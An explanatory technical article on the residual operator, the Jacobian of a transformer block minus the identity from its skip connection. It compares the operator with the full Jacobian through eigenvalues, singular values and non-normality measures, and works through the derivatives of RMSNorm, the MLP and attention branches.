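# Separating what a transformer layer learns from its skip connection: the residual operator

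## Layers, skip connections and the residual operator

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It represents each token of a text (a word or part of a word) as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a correction and adds it to the layer's input. A path called a skip connection carries the input unchanged to this addition.

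Because the skip connection adds a layer's input to its learned correction, a small change in the input passes straight through to the output and also changes the correction. The derivative of the layer is therefore the identity matrix plus a second matrix, which Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, call the residual operator. The identity is the same in every layer and at every stage of training, so it doesn't show what a particular layer has learned. Where the learned part is small, the identity also dominates most measurements of the full derivative. Subtracting the identity allows the learned part to be studied separately.

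### A block as two additions

A transformer layer, or block, has two sublayers. Attention brings information from other tokens' vectors into a token's own vector. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each token separately: it multiplies the vector by a matrix that makes it roughly four times longer, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by another matrix that brings the vector back to its original length. If h is the vector for one token, the block computes

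h′ = h + a(h)

h″ = h′ + m(h′)

where a is the attention branch and m is the MLP branch. A branch is everything that happens off the skip connection, including a normalisation step that rescales the vector to a standard size. (The attention branch also depends on the other tokens' vectors, which this notation leaves out.) Substituting one line into the other gives h″ = h + f(h), with f(h) = a(h) + m(h + a(h)). The vector f(h) is the block's update.

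The original 2017 transformer applied normalisation after the addition, on the skip path itself. *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) describes Pre-Norm as the canonical arrangement today. Pre-Norm normalises only the input to each branch, so the skip path carries its input unchanged and the two equations hold exactly.

### Why the skip connection is there

Skip connections came into general use through image recognition. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced the residual network, or ResNet, in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* to deal with a problem they called degradation. Past a certain depth, extra layers made an image classifier worse even on the images it had trained on, so overfitting could not explain the problem. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, their 34-layer network without skip connections had an error of 28.54%, against 27.94% for an 18-layer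 one.

This is odd, because the deeper network could match the shallower one by copying its 18 layers and having the others pass their input through unchanged. Training did not find that solution or anything as good. He and colleagues therefore had each group of a few layers learn only the difference F(x) = H(x) − x between the desired output H(x) and the input x, with a skip connection adding x back. When the best output is close to the input, the layers need only push F towards zero. With skip connections and no extra parameters, the error of the 34-layer network fell to 25.03%, lower than that of its 18-layer counterpart (27.88%).

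Kaiming He and colleagues doubted a common explanation for this success, which is that gradients, the derivatives that training uses to adjust the weights, shrink to nothing in deep plain networks but not in residual ones. Their plain networks already had normalisation layers, and they confirmed that the gradients had reasonable sizes. They guessed that deep plain networks might converge extremely slowly, but left the cause open.

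The same group, He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), argued in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* that the skip path should pass its input along unchanged. The output of a deep layer is then the output of any earlier layer plus the sum of the branches in between, so the gradient at the earlier layer contains a term that bypasses all the weights. If every skip connection is multiplied by a constant λ, that term is multiplied by λ at each step. Over the 54 residual units of their 110-layer test network, a λ of 0.5 would shrink it by a factor of more than 10^16.

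The experiments supported this. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the 110-layer network had a test error of 6.61% with ordinary skip connections. Halving the skip while leaving the branch at full strength made training fail, which the paper defined as an error above 20%. Halving both gave a test error of 12.35%. Another version put a small learned transformation on the skip path. It had more parameters and could have learned the identity, but its test error was 12.22% and its training error also rose. The problem was therefore optimisation, not what the network could express. A layer's derivative contains the identity because designers added the skip connection to make training work.

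### The residual stream

In a transformer with clear skip paths, the vector after any block is the token's initial embedding plus every update so far. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, an Anthropic work on reverse-engineering language models, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running sum the residual stream. They trace the design to highway networks and LSTMs, both older than the ResNet. They also note that ResNets usually apply a nonlinear function to the sum itself, whereas the transformer's stream is purely additive.

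In this view, the residual stream does no processing. Each sublayer "reads" from it through a linear projection and "writes" to it by adding a result. What one sublayer adds stays available to all later ones unless something removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such removal in some MLP neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions, so that the neurons subtract what they detect.

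The additive algebra holds for any Pre-Norm transformer. The more detailed claims have less support, because the work mostly analysed attention-only toy models with at most two layers and set normalisation aside. Still, viewing the stream as a shared sum has influenced how researchers study a layer, leading them to look at what it adds to the stream. The residual operator applies the same idea to derivatives.

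### The Jacobian and the residual operator

A block is nonlinear, but a smooth function is almost linear near any particular input. Adding a small perturbation δ to the input h changes the output by approximately Jδ, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the derivative of output coordinate i with respect to input coordinate j. The error in this approximation shrinks with the square of the size of δ. J is therefore the best linear description of the block at h, and it generally differs between inputs.

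Differentiating h + f(h) gives

J = I + R

where I is the identity matrix and R, the residual operator, is the derivative of f. It is the derivative counterpart of the subtraction in the original ResNet, where F(x) was H(x) − x.

If R multiplies a perturbation by r, then J multiplies it by 1 + r. When r = 0, the block adds nothing to the perturbation, which passes through unchanged. When r = 1, the perturbation doubles. When r = −1, J multiplies the perturbation by zero, so the block erases it.

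Through attention, a change to one token's vector can also alter the output for later tokens. Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024) define a separate skip-free matrix for each pair of input and output tokens in *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*. The skip connection joins each token only to itself, so the full derivative for two different tokens contains no identity term to subtract. Fernando and Guitchounts instead feed each block a single token at a time, which makes J one square matrix (4,096 by 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta) but leaves out any effect of one token on another.

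### Four ways to describe a matrix

Matrices of that size are too large to read entry by entry, so researchers summarise them. Four summaries appear repeatedly. Two-by-two matrices, which move points around in a plane, are enough to show what each summary measures.

An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector whose direction it preserves. The matrix with 2 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has eigenvalues 2 and 0.5, because it doubles any vector along the horizontal axis and halves any vector along the vertical axis. A quarter turn of the plane preserves no direction, and its eigenvalues are the complex numbers i and −i. Complex pairs like this one indicate rotation.

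Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches or shrinks vectors, whether or not it preserves their directions. Applying the matrix to every point on a circle of radius 1 produces an ellipse, and the singular values are half the lengths of its long and short axes. For the diagonal matrix they are again 2 and 0.5. For the quarter turn both are 1, because rotation leaves the circle unchanged. Each singular value has an input direction and an output direction. The matrix maps a perturbation along the input direction to one along the output direction and multiplies its length by the singular value.

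The condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest. It is 1 for the quarter turn and 4 for the diagonal matrix. A matrix with a condition number near 1 is well conditioned and stretches all directions by about the same amount. One with a very large condition number is strongly anisotropic, meaning it stretches some directions far more than others. If the ellipse collapses to a line, the condition number is infinite.

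Non-normality is the least familiar of the four. A matrix is normal if it commutes with its transpose, and both matrices so far are normal. A matrix with 0.9 and 0.5 on the diagonal, 5 in the upper right corner and 0 in the lower left is not. Its eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.5, yet it sends the vertical vector (0, 1) to (5, 0.5), which is about five times as long. Applying the matrix twice more increases the length to about 7.6, and after that the vector shrinks. The vector grows at first because the directions belonging to the two eigenvalues are less than five degrees apart, whereas in a normal matrix they would be at right angles. This stretching is visible in the singular values, about 5.1 and 0.09, but not in the eigenvalues. In a stack of layers, a perturbation can therefore grow a great deal over a few steps even if every eigenvalue is below 1.

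### What the identity can hide

Fernando and Guitchounts's central claim about the residual operator is that a layer whose J looks well conditioned may have a highly anisotropic R. Suppose R is a diagonal matrix with entries 0.2 and 0.001. Its condition number is 200, since the branch responds 200 times as strongly to horizontal perturbations as to vertical ones. Adding the identity gives a J with diagonal entries 1.2 and 1.001, and a condition number of about 1.2. Anyone who looked only at J would conclude that the layer has hardly any preferred direction, when nearly everything it has learned concerns the horizontal one.

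The claim is only about what can happen, and J is not always well conditioned. Fernando and Guitchounts find condition numbers around a million for J itself in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B. A large condition number for R can also mislead, because it can come from a very small minimum singular value as easily as from a large maximum one. In the example, changing 0.001 to 0.0001 would multiply R's condition number by ten but barely change what the layer does.

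Researchers applied this idea to image networks before language models. In *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems*, Rothauge, Hu and colleagues (2019) studied how small disturbances of an image grow or shrink inside two trained ResNets, with 56 and 110 layers. They wrote the Jacobian of each residual unit as the identity plus the derivative of the branch, with an extra factor for the nonlinear function that these networks apply after the addition, and computed its singular values. Most were 1, and they barely changed from image to image. When Rothauge and colleagues multiplied the skip connection by a constant, the plateau at 1 moved to that constant, which is good evidence that it came from the skip. But the plateau also depended on the branch, since it disappeared when they replaced the trained weights with random noise of the same overall size. In *Residual Alignment*, Li and Papyan (2024)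 left out the skip's contribution and studied what they called Residual Jacobians, whose leading singular vectors line up across the depth of trained image networks. Aubry and colleagues computed the same skip-free matrix in more than 30 language models and report that a similar alignment correlates with better benchmark scores. Fernando and Guitchounts then computed both J and R in three language models, and examined eigenvalues as well as the singular values used in the earlier studies.

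The argument against subtracting the identity is that a layer transforms a perturbation by the full Jacobian J, not by R, so the identity is part of the computation. Fernando and Guitchounts themselves base most of their analysis on J. Recent work by Everett gives another reason to take the identity seriously, because in untrained stacks of MLP blocks the skip path preserves directions of variation that the branches alone would gradually lose.

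## What subtracting the identity changes and what it leaves unchanged

J and R contain the same information, since subtracting 1 from each diagonal entry of J gives R. The choice between them matters because researchers work with summaries of these matrices, and subtracting the identity changes some summaries a great deal and others not at all. These effects follow from algebra alone, so they hold for every layer with a plain skip path, trained or untrained. They also hold for a Jacobian averaged over many inputs, because the average of I + R is I plus the average of R.

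### Eigenvectors and non-normality

Suppose v is an eigenvector of R with eigenvalue μ. Then Jv = v + Rv = (1 + μ)v, so v is also an eigenvector of J, with eigenvalue 1 + μ. In *Chaos in reason*, a study of how perturbations travel through language models, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) write that the eigenvalues "merely shift by 1".

Each eigenvalue of J is an eigenvalue of R plus 1. Adding a real number doesn't change imaginary parts, so J and R have the same number of complex pairs. If most of a layer's eigenvalues are complex, then most of the branch's are too. But the amount of rotation does change. If R has the eigenvalues 0.1i and −0.1i, it turns the plane by 90 degrees and shrinks it to a tenth of its size. J then has the eigenvalues 1 + 0.1i and 1 − 0.1i, so it turns the plane by less than six degrees.

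Whether a matrix is normal depends on its commutator with its transpose. Writing Rᵀ for the transpose of R,

JJᵀ = I + R + Rᵀ + RRᵀ

JᵀJ = I + R + Rᵀ + RᵀR

Since J = I + R, the terms I, R and Rᵀ appear in both JJᵀ and JᵀJ and cancel on subtraction, leaving JJᵀ − JᵀJ = RRᵀ − RᵀR. J is therefore normal exactly when R is, so the skip connection neither creates nor removes non-normality.

To measure the degree of non-normality, mathematicians use the Schur form, which exists for every square matrix A:

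A = Q(Λ + N)Q*

Here Q is a unitary matrix, the complex-number counterpart of a rotation or reflection, and Q* is its inverse. Λ is diagonal and holds the eigenvalues. N is strictly upper triangular, so all its nonzero entries lie above the diagonal. In the coordinates that Q defines, Λ scales each coordinate separately, while N feeds later coordinates into earlier ones, never the reverse. If A is normal, N is zero.

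Adding the identity to R = Q(Λ + N)Q* gives J = Q(I + Λ + N)Q*, because QQ* = I. This changes only the diagonal and leaves Q and N the same. Fernando and Guitchounts rescaled N in J and then repeated the experiment on R as a check. The two results could therefore differ only because of the choice of Q and numerical error.

The size of N measures non-normality as a single number, called Henrici's departure from normality. We measure size with the Frobenius norm ‖A‖, the square root of the sum of the squared absolute values of A's entries. Q does not affect this norm, so ‖A‖² equals the sum of the squared absolute eigenvalues plus ‖N‖². A matrix can have several Schur forms with different N, but Nicholas Higham points out in *What Is a (Non)normal Matrix?* (2020) that ‖N‖ is the same in all of them. J and R have the same departure from normality because they share N.

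Higham describes two other measures, and subtracting the identity changes neither. One is the distance to the nearest normal matrix, which is the same for J and R because any matrix E that makes R normal when added to it does the same for J. The other is the condition number of the matrix of eigenvectors, which is also the same because J and R have the same eigenvectors.

### Why J can look more normal than R

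Many studies divide Henrici's departure by the norm of the whole matrix, which gives a number between 0 and 1. *Illusions of Criticality* (2024) shows that this ratio approaches 1 for strongly non-normal matrices. Fernando and Guitchounts use the same ratio for language models.

The division breaks the tie between J and R, because the two matrices have the same N but different norms. Writing δ for the divided departure,

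δ(J) = ‖N‖ / ‖J‖ = (‖N‖ / ‖R‖) × (‖R‖ / ‖J‖) = δ(R) × ‖R‖ / ‖J‖

The last factor is the residual norm ratio. If it is 0.5, the divided departure of J is half that of R, whatever the branch has learned. If R stays equally non-normal throughout the network but shrinks with depth, J will look more and more normal, and someone who measured only J might conclude that later layers compute something simpler. Fernando and Guitchounts found that in Llama 3.1 8B, the divided departure of J and the residual norm ratio fall together as depth increases.

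When J looks much more normal than R, it is because R is small compared with the identity. The identity has a Frobenius norm of √d, where d is the length of the token vector, so ‖J‖ is at most √d + ‖R‖. The ratio can therefore be below one half only if ‖R‖ is below √d, which is 64 for vectors of length 4,096.

The ratio can also exceed 1 when the branch cancels most of what the skip path carries. For example, if R has −0.9 in both diagonal entries, 0.5 in the upper right corner and 0 in the lower left, its divided departure is 0.37. Adding the identity changes the diagonal entries to 0.1 and leaves the other entries unchanged. The divided departure of J is then 0.96, so the full Jacobian looks far less normal than the branch.

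### Singular values

Singular values have no such simple rule. If δ is now a perturbation of length 1, J stretches it to a length whose square is

‖Jδ‖² = 1 + 2δᵀRδ + ‖Rδ‖²

Jaca and colleagues use this expansion to show why the singular values of J do not follow from those of R. The middle term depends on the angle between the perturbation δ and the branch's response Rδ. Suppose δ has length 1 and Rδ has length 0.1. J stretches the perturbation to 1.1 if the response points the same way, shrinks it to 0.9 if the response points the opposite way, and stretches it to only 1.005 if the two are at right angles. The singular values of R cannot distinguish these cases because they depend only on the length of Rδ, which is 0.1 in all three.

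For a response of a given size, the output perturbation is longest when the response points exactly along the input perturbation and shortest when it points exactly against it. If s is the spectral norm of R, its largest singular value, then J multiplies the length of every perturbation by a factor between 1 − s and 1 + s. Every singular value of J therefore lies within s of 1. This is a special case of Weyl's bound. Higham's *Singular Value Inequalities* (2021) states that bound for any two matrices of the same shape, whose corresponding singular values differ by at most the spectral norm of the difference between the matrices.

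When s is below 1, the condition number of J is at most (1 + s)/(1 − s). With s = 0.2, the bound is 1.5, even if the condition number of R is infinite. In Llama's early layers, J has a condition number of a million, which is possible only if s is at least 0.999998, so the branches there cannot be small.

*Geometric and Spectral Alignment for Deep Neural Network I* (2026) considers networks of L layers in which the size of each R shrinks in proportion to 1/L. The singular values of every J then approach 1 as the network gets deeper, whatever the branches compute. The paper also finds that, to first order, the largest singular value of J is 1 plus the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of R, (R + Rᵀ)/2. Numerical analysts call this eigenvalue the logarithmic norm of R for the 2-norm, as *What Is the Logarithmic Norm?* (2022) explains. The antisymmetric part of R has no first-order effect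 because it maps every perturbation to a vector at right angles to it. A small branch that mostly rotates directions into one another therefore barely changes the singular values of J.

The singular vectors also change. The input directions of R are the eigenvectors of RᵀR, while those of J are the eigenvectors of R + Rᵀ + RᵀR. If R is normal, the two matrices can share a set of singular vectors, and each eigenvalue μ of R gives a singular value of |μ| for R and |1 + μ| for J. Ranking the vectors by singular value can therefore give a different order for each matrix.

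Any summary that depends on the singular values or vectors, such as the condition number or the effective rank, changes with them. The effective rank is roughly the number of directions with non-negligible singular values. It is the exponential of the entropy of the squared singular values, after they are scaled to sum to 1. A matrix with n equal nonzero singular values and zeros elsewhere has an effective rank of n.

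### A reflection, an erasure and a shear

Small examples show how far J and R can differ. In the first two rows below, v is a unit vector in d dimensions, and multiplying a vector by vvᵀ keeps only its component along v. The shear is the matrix R = [[0, a], [0, 0]].

| Example | Eigenvalues of R | Eigenvalues of J | Singular values of R | Singular values of J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection, R = −2vvᵀ | −2, rest 0 | −1, rest 1 | 2, rest 0 | all 1 |
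| Erasure, R = −vvᵀ | −1, rest 0 | 0, rest 1 | 1, rest 0 | 0, rest 1 |
| Shear, a = 3 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 3.30, 0.30 |
| Shear, a = 0.5 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0 | 1.28, 0.78 |

The reflection reverses the component along v and leaves the components orthogonal to v unchanged. *Geometric and Dynamic Scaling in Deep Transformers* (2026) proves that the matrix I − 2vvᵀ is symmetric and orthogonal, so the reflection preserves all lengths. J therefore has a condition number of 1 and an effective rank of d, the same as a layer that does nothing. R has rank one, and its only nonzero singular value corresponds to the direction v. By Weyl's bound, a small R keeps the singular values of J near 1, but the converse is false. The reversal does appear in the eigenvalues of J, one of which is −1.

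In the erasure, R = −vvᵀ, v is the strongest direction of R and the weakest direction of J, because J removes the component along v entirely. Elhage and colleagues suspected some neurons of deleting information, and such neurons would contribute this kind of term. The singular values of R alone can't identify an erasure, because R = +vvᵀ has the same singular values but doubles the component along v. The singular values of J distinguish the two cases, since the value for v is 0 in the erasure and 2 in the doubling.

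Researchers have built both operations into a network's skip path. *Deep Delta Learning* (2026) replaces the identity there with I − βkkᵀ, where the network computes the direction k and the gate β as it runs. For fixed k and β, this matrix has one eigenvalue of 1 − β and the rest are 1. It is the identity at β = 0, erases the component along k at β = 1, and is a reflection at β = 2. *The EΔ-MHC-Geo Transformer* (2026) proves that only β = 0 and β = 2 preserve all lengths. For values in between, the matrix shrinks any vector with a component along k. The full layer also writes a new value into the stream, so it is not a reflection even at β = 2.

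The shear is relevant to a measure that Fernando and Guitchounts call self-alignment. They compute how much the subspace spanned by a matrix's k leading input directions overlaps with the subspace spanned by its k leading output directions, using k = 64 for their models. The result is 1 if the subspaces coincide and about k/d if they are unrelated.

With k = 1, the self-alignment of R in the shear is 0 for every a, because R takes the vertical direction to the horizontal one. J stretches the plane along two perpendicular directions and then turns it by an angle whose tangent is a/2. Its leading output direction is therefore its leading input direction turned by that angle, and its self-alignment is the squared cosine of the angle, 4/(a² + 4). This is 0.31 at a = 3 and 0.94 at a = 0.5. The branch differs only in strength between the two cases, but by this measure J goes from strongly misaligned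 to nearly symmetric. Fernando and Guitchounts checked for this effect in Llama and found that R's self-alignment stayed low in the layers where J's rose.

The divided Henrici departure behaves the same way. It is 1 for R at every a, but for J it is 0.90 at a = 3 and 0.33 at a = 0.5. The undivided departure equals a for both matrices.

Rotations are orthogonal matrices, which Higham lists among the normal matrices, so Fernando and Guitchounts conflate rotation with non-normality when they describe layers with low self-alignment as non-normal "near-pure rotators". All the singular values of a pure rotation are equal, so the choice of leading directions is arbitrary, and in many dimensions the rotation's self-alignment can depend on that choice. Low self-alignment combined with a high Henrici departure suggests a layer closer to the shear, which sends its most sensitive input direction to a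 different output direction. Such a layer may also rotate, but any rotation has to come from its complex eigenvalues.

### R as the derivative of a rate of change

One argument for R doesn't depend on the identity being a nuisance. *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks* (Haber and Ruthotto, 2017) treats a residual network as a numerical solution to a differential equation, an equation for the rate at which a state changes. The simplest way to solve such an equation numerically is the forward Euler method, which repeatedly computes the current rate, multiplies it by a short time step, and adds the result to the state. A residual layer has the same form, with depth in place of time, so a transformer block h + f(h) is an Euler step of length 1 with f as the rate.

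In this reading, R is the derivative of the rate of change with respect to the state. The identity comes from the Euler method and appears whatever the equation is, so subtracting it leaves the part that describes the system. If the equation changes slowly enough over time, nearby states separate when an eigenvalue of R has a positive real part and converge when all the eigenvalues have negative real parts.

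Haber and Ruthotto illustrated this with three networks. Each had ten identical layers, two-dimensional states and a time step of 0.1. The first had a weight matrix with both eigenvalues equal to 2, and its states moved away from the origin and from each other. The second had eigenvalues of −2, and its states collapsed towards the origin. This network is stable, but it wipes out the differences between inputs, which also makes gradients vanish. The third had eigenvalues i and −i, and its states rotated while keeping their distances. Near the origin, the eigenvalues of R in these networks are 0.2, −0.2 and ±0.1i, so the sign of the real part distinguishes the three behaviours. The eigenvalues of J are 1.2, 0.8 and 1 ± 0.1i, all close to 1.

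But a network takes finite steps, so Haber and Ruthotto add a second condition, that the absolute value of 1 + μ must not exceed 1 for any eigenvalue μ of the step. Each 1 + μ is an eigenvalue of J. By this standard their rotating network is slightly unstable, because 1 + 0.1i has absolute value 1.005. A perturbation grows by only 5% over ten layers, but over a thousand layers it would grow by a factor of about 145 if the network stayed in the range where it is roughly linear. With larger steps, a network can meet the first condition and badly violate the second. For example, an eigenvalue of −3 for R means rapid convergence in the differential equation, but J multiplies the perturbation by −2 and so doubles its length at every layer.

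Whether the differential equation describes a real network depends on how smoothly the branches change with depth. *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (Sander, Ablin and Peyré, 2022) bounds the distance between the two when each branch is scaled by one over the number of layers. Without smoothness, this distance need not shrink as layers are added. In one of the paper's examples, the weights alternate between 1 and −1, and each branch outputs the square of its weight. Starting from 0, the network outputs 1. In the differential equation, the weights vary continuously between 1 and −1, so they pass through values near 0 and the output is only 1/3.

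Sander and colleagues also show that if the branches are linear and start out similar in neighbouring layers, and the initial loss is small enough, gradient descent keeps them similar and the network approaches a differential equation as it gets deeper. In practice, a training method that reconstructs earlier activations by stepping backwards through the layers failed on a 101-layer image network, although it worked on much deeper networks that began with identical weights in every layer. The differential equation therefore describes only some residual networks well.

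A smooth flow cannot produce the reflection or the erasure. *Momentum Residual Neural Networks* (2021) explains that following a first-order differential equation for a fixed time always gives an invertible map that preserves orientation. An erasure isn't invertible, and a reflection reverses orientation. *Augmented Neural ODEs* (2019) tested the one-dimensional case by training a differential equation to swap −1 and 1. The two paths would have to cross, which solutions of a differential equation cannot do, and the trained model sent every input to 0 instead. A residual layer can make the swap because it jumps from one point to the other. R is still the derivative of such a layer's update, but treating it as the derivative of a smooth flow is a mistake.

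### Growth, stability and gradients depend on J

A block multiplies a perturbation by J, the identity plus the branch's derivative, so any claim about growth or shrinkage has to use J. The same is true of training, because in the backpropagation equation that Sander and colleagues write out, the gradient at a layer's input is Jᵀ times the gradient at its output.

The difference is large even for modest networks. Suppose R has a spectral norm of 0.1 in each of 32 layers. A gradient that went through the branches alone would shrink by a factor of at least 10^32, which would suggest that the network could not train. With the skip connections included, Weyl's bound puts the gradient between 0.03 and 21 times its original length.

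Research on signal propagation, or how differences between inputs grow or shrink with depth, uses the full derivative for this reason. In the work that Jaca and colleagues review, randomly initialised networks without skip connections have two phases: an ordered phase, where the differences shrink exponentially, and a chaotic phase, where they grow exponentially. The spectrum of the layer Jacobian determines which phase a network is in, and trainable networks are near the boundary, called the "edge of chaos". Skip connections soften the transition by replacing exponential growth or decay with slower, polynomial growth or decay. This effect comes from the identity, so it can't be seen after the identity is subtracted.

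Jaca and colleagues add a case specific to transformers. The normalisation step at the start of a branch removes the part of a perturbation that points along the token's own vector, so R sends a perturbation in that direction to zero. The skip path still carries it at full strength to later layers.

Stability over many steps depends on the eigenvalues of J. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) studies small models that apply the same block repeatedly until the output settles. Their skip path has a carry factor ρ in place of 1, so the eigenvalues shift by ρ. In most settings, the largest singular value of the full Jacobian was above 1, so some perturbations grow in a single pass. The models that settled did so because the largest absolute eigenvalue was below 1, which means that repeated passes eventually shrink every small perturbation. The gap between these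 two values comes from non-normality, which is due to the branch because adding a multiple of the identity doesn't change N. The eigenvalues give only the eventual rate of decay near the settled state, not the size of any earlier growth.

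## What the derivatives of the attention and MLP branches contain

The chain rule breaks the residual operator R of a block into simpler matrices. Some are weight matrices, which are fixed after training. Others contain the slopes of nonlinear functions at the current input. The remaining factor is the derivative of the normalisation step, which makes R shrink as the residual stream grows. Because of this derivative, multiplying the R of a single branch by that branch's input also gives zero, even when the update is large.

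### The normalisation step

Write x for the vector that enters a branch, |x| for its length and d for its number of entries. Many current models use RMSNorm, which divides x by the root mean square of its entries:

n(x) = √d x / |x|

This formula omits a learned factor for each entry, which the next weight matrix can absorb, and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

As noted earlier, normalisation removes any perturbation along x, since it changes only the vector's length. A small perturbation at right angles to x turns the vector and, to first order, leaves its length alone, so it passes through with the factor √d/|x|. The derivative is therefore

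n′(x) = (√d / |x|) (I − xxᵀ / |x|²)

Jaca and colleagues derive the same formula. They add that LayerNorm, an older method that first subtracts the mean of the entries, has the same structure.

The factor 1/|x| affects every comparison between layers. If the stream doubles in length but keeps its direction, the branch produces the same update, because its normalised input is the same. But R is half as large, because it takes a perturbation twice as large to turn the longer vector by the same angle.

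If all updates had roughly the same length, the stream would grow with depth and R would shrink, even if every branch had equally large weights. Aubry and colleagues found evenly spaced updates in untrained language models, where the largest singular values of R tended to fall with depth. In most trained models, the stream instead grew exponentially. This requires updates that grow with the stream, which counteracts the 1/|x| factor, and the largest singular values in the trained models showed no consistent trend with depth. The size of R in a late layer thus depends on both the strength of the branch and the length of the stream at that layer.

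### The MLP branch

In its simplest form, the MLP branch is m(x) = W_out φ(W_in n(x)), where φ is the nonlinear function. Its derivative is

M = W_out D W_in n′(x)

where D is a diagonal matrix with the slope of φ at each hidden neuron. M is a sum with one term per neuron. Each neuron responds to perturbations along its input weights, multiplies the response by its current slope, and adds the result to the stream along its output weights. If φ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, every slope is 0 or 1 and the inactive neurons drop out of the sum. An active neuron whose output weights are the negative of its input weights v contributes −vvᵀ before normalisation, which is the erasure from the earlier examples.

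Llama and many other recent models use a variant called SwiGLU, which has two input matrices and multiplies their results entry by entry:

m(x) = W_out (SiLU(W_gate u) ⊙ W_up u), with u = n(x)

SiLU(z) is z times the sigmoid of z, a smooth step from 0 to 1. The product rule gives two terms:

M = W_out [diag(s) W_up + diag(g) W_gate] n′(x)

Here s holds the gate values SiLU(W_gate u), and g holds the entries of W_up u multiplied by the slopes of the gates. A perturbation can therefore change what passes through the gates and also open or close them.

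Jaca and colleagues measured the full matrix in front of n′(x) in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, and repeated the measurements on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. The largest singular value exceeded 1 in every layer. In all but the first few layers, random perturbations of length 1 also came out with an average squared length above 1, and this average rose towards the end of the network. The researchers could predict the average well from the sizes of the weight matrices and the mean squares of s and g, without knowing how the rows of the weight matrices correlate. The prediction was less accurate in the second and third layers, where a few outlier tokens raised the average.

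Jaca and colleagues conclude that the MLP generally expands perturbations. But the derivative of the normalisation, n′(x), acts on a perturbation to the stream before the MLP does. If the root mean square of the stream is 10, normalisation shrinks the perturbation by a factor of at least 10, and an MLP that then multiplies its length by 5 leaves it at most half as long as it was originally. They describe this effect but exclude it from their MLP measurements, so the measurements don't show whether the branch as a whole expands perturbations to the stream.

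### The attention branch

An attention head gives token i a weight α_ij for each token j up to and including i. The weights are positive and add up to 1. With u_j for the normalised vector of token j and V for the product of the head's value and output matrices, the head's output is

y_i = Σ_j α_ij V u_j

and the branch adds up the outputs of all its heads. Perturbing the vector of token k changes y_i along two paths, one through the content that token i receives and one through the weights:

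∂y_i/∂x_k = (α_ik V + T_ik) n′(x_k)

The first term is the value path, where the attention weights stay fixed. T_ik is the pattern path, which describes how the attention weights change. There is one such matrix for each pair of tokens.

The weights come from scores of the form u_iᵀ Q u_j, where Q combines the head's query and key matrices. (Many models also make Q depend on the distance between the tokens.) A function called softmax turns the scores into weights. If k and i are different tokens, perturbing token k changes only one of token i's scores. Raising that score takes weight from the other tokens and gives it to token k, so the output moves from its current average y_i towards V u_k:

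T_ik = α_ik (V u_k − y_i)(u_iᵀ Q)

This matrix has rank one, so only one component of the perturbation affects the output, and the output can move only along one line. If k and i are the same token, all the scores change because they all use token i's query, so T_ii is a sum of many such terms.

The pattern path vanishes when one token has all the attention weight. Otherwise, the derivative of softmax is nonzero. Its largest singular value is at most 1/2, and it reaches 1/2 when two tokens split the weight evenly. In the model that Jaca and colleagues studied, the entropy of the attention weights was between 0.4 and 0.8 of its maximum, so the pattern path was active.

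Jaca and colleagues argue that because the attention weights add up to 1, the value path only averages perturbations and can't stretch them by more than the largest singular value of V. This bound holds for each output token separately but not for the whole sequence. If N tokens all put their full weight on the first token, a perturbation of that token appears in N outputs, and its total length grows by a factor of √N. In their measurements, the norm of the derivative for the whole sequence grew roughly as √N. They attribute this growth to the nonlinear coupling between tokens, but the value path alone could produce it.

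When the input has only one token, its attention weight is 1 regardless of its vector. The pattern path therefore disappears, and the attention derivative is the sum of all heads' V matrices, multiplied by n′(x). Fernando and Guitchounts used this setting, so their spectra leave out the effect of changing attention weights.

### How the two branches combine

In a sequential block, the MLP works on the stream after attention has added its update. If A is the derivative of the attention branch, the chain rule gives

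J = (I + M)(I + A) = I + A + M + MA

so R = A + M + MA, with M taken at x + a(x) instead of x. The term MA is the MLP's response to the change in attention's output. Some models, including the Pythia series whose training checkpoints Aubry and colleagues studied, compute both branches from the same input and add both results at once. The residual operator of such a parallel block is simply R = A + M.

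If the largest singular values of A and M are both 0.1, the largest singular value of MA is at most 0.01, and ignoring MA introduces little error. If both are 3, it can reach 9. MA can also create effects that neither branch has. Suppose A turns vertical perturbations into horizontal ones of twice the length, M turns horizontal ones into vertical ones of twice the length, and both send everything else to zero. In a parallel block, R has eigenvalues 2 and −2. In a sequential block, MA also makes vertical perturbations four times as long, and the eigenvalues become 4.83 and −0.83. To find out whether a feature of R comes from attention or from the MLP, researchers have to measure the branches separately.

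A sequential block has two skip connections, and subtracting one identity removes only the path that bypasses both branches. The term A in R is attention's response carried to the output by the skip connection around the MLP. For two different tokens, J has no identity to subtract, but the block's derivative still includes that skip connection because it equals (I + M) times the attention matrix for the pair.

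### Why R does not give the update

The rightmost factor in the derivative of a Pre-Norm branch is n′(x), which sends x to zero. So Rx = 0 for the branch, apart from the effect of the small constant in RMSNorm. In attention, the matrix for each pair of tokens i and k likewise sends x_k to zero.

Consider a two-dimensional branch f(x) = Wx/|x| with W = [[0, 1], [0, 0]] and the input x = (3, 4). The length of x is 5, so the update is (0.8, 0). The derivative is

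R = [[−0.096, 0.072], [0, 0]]

and the first entry of Rx is −0.288 + 0.288 = 0. R is correct here, because making x longer really doesn't change the update. It just doesn't contain the update.

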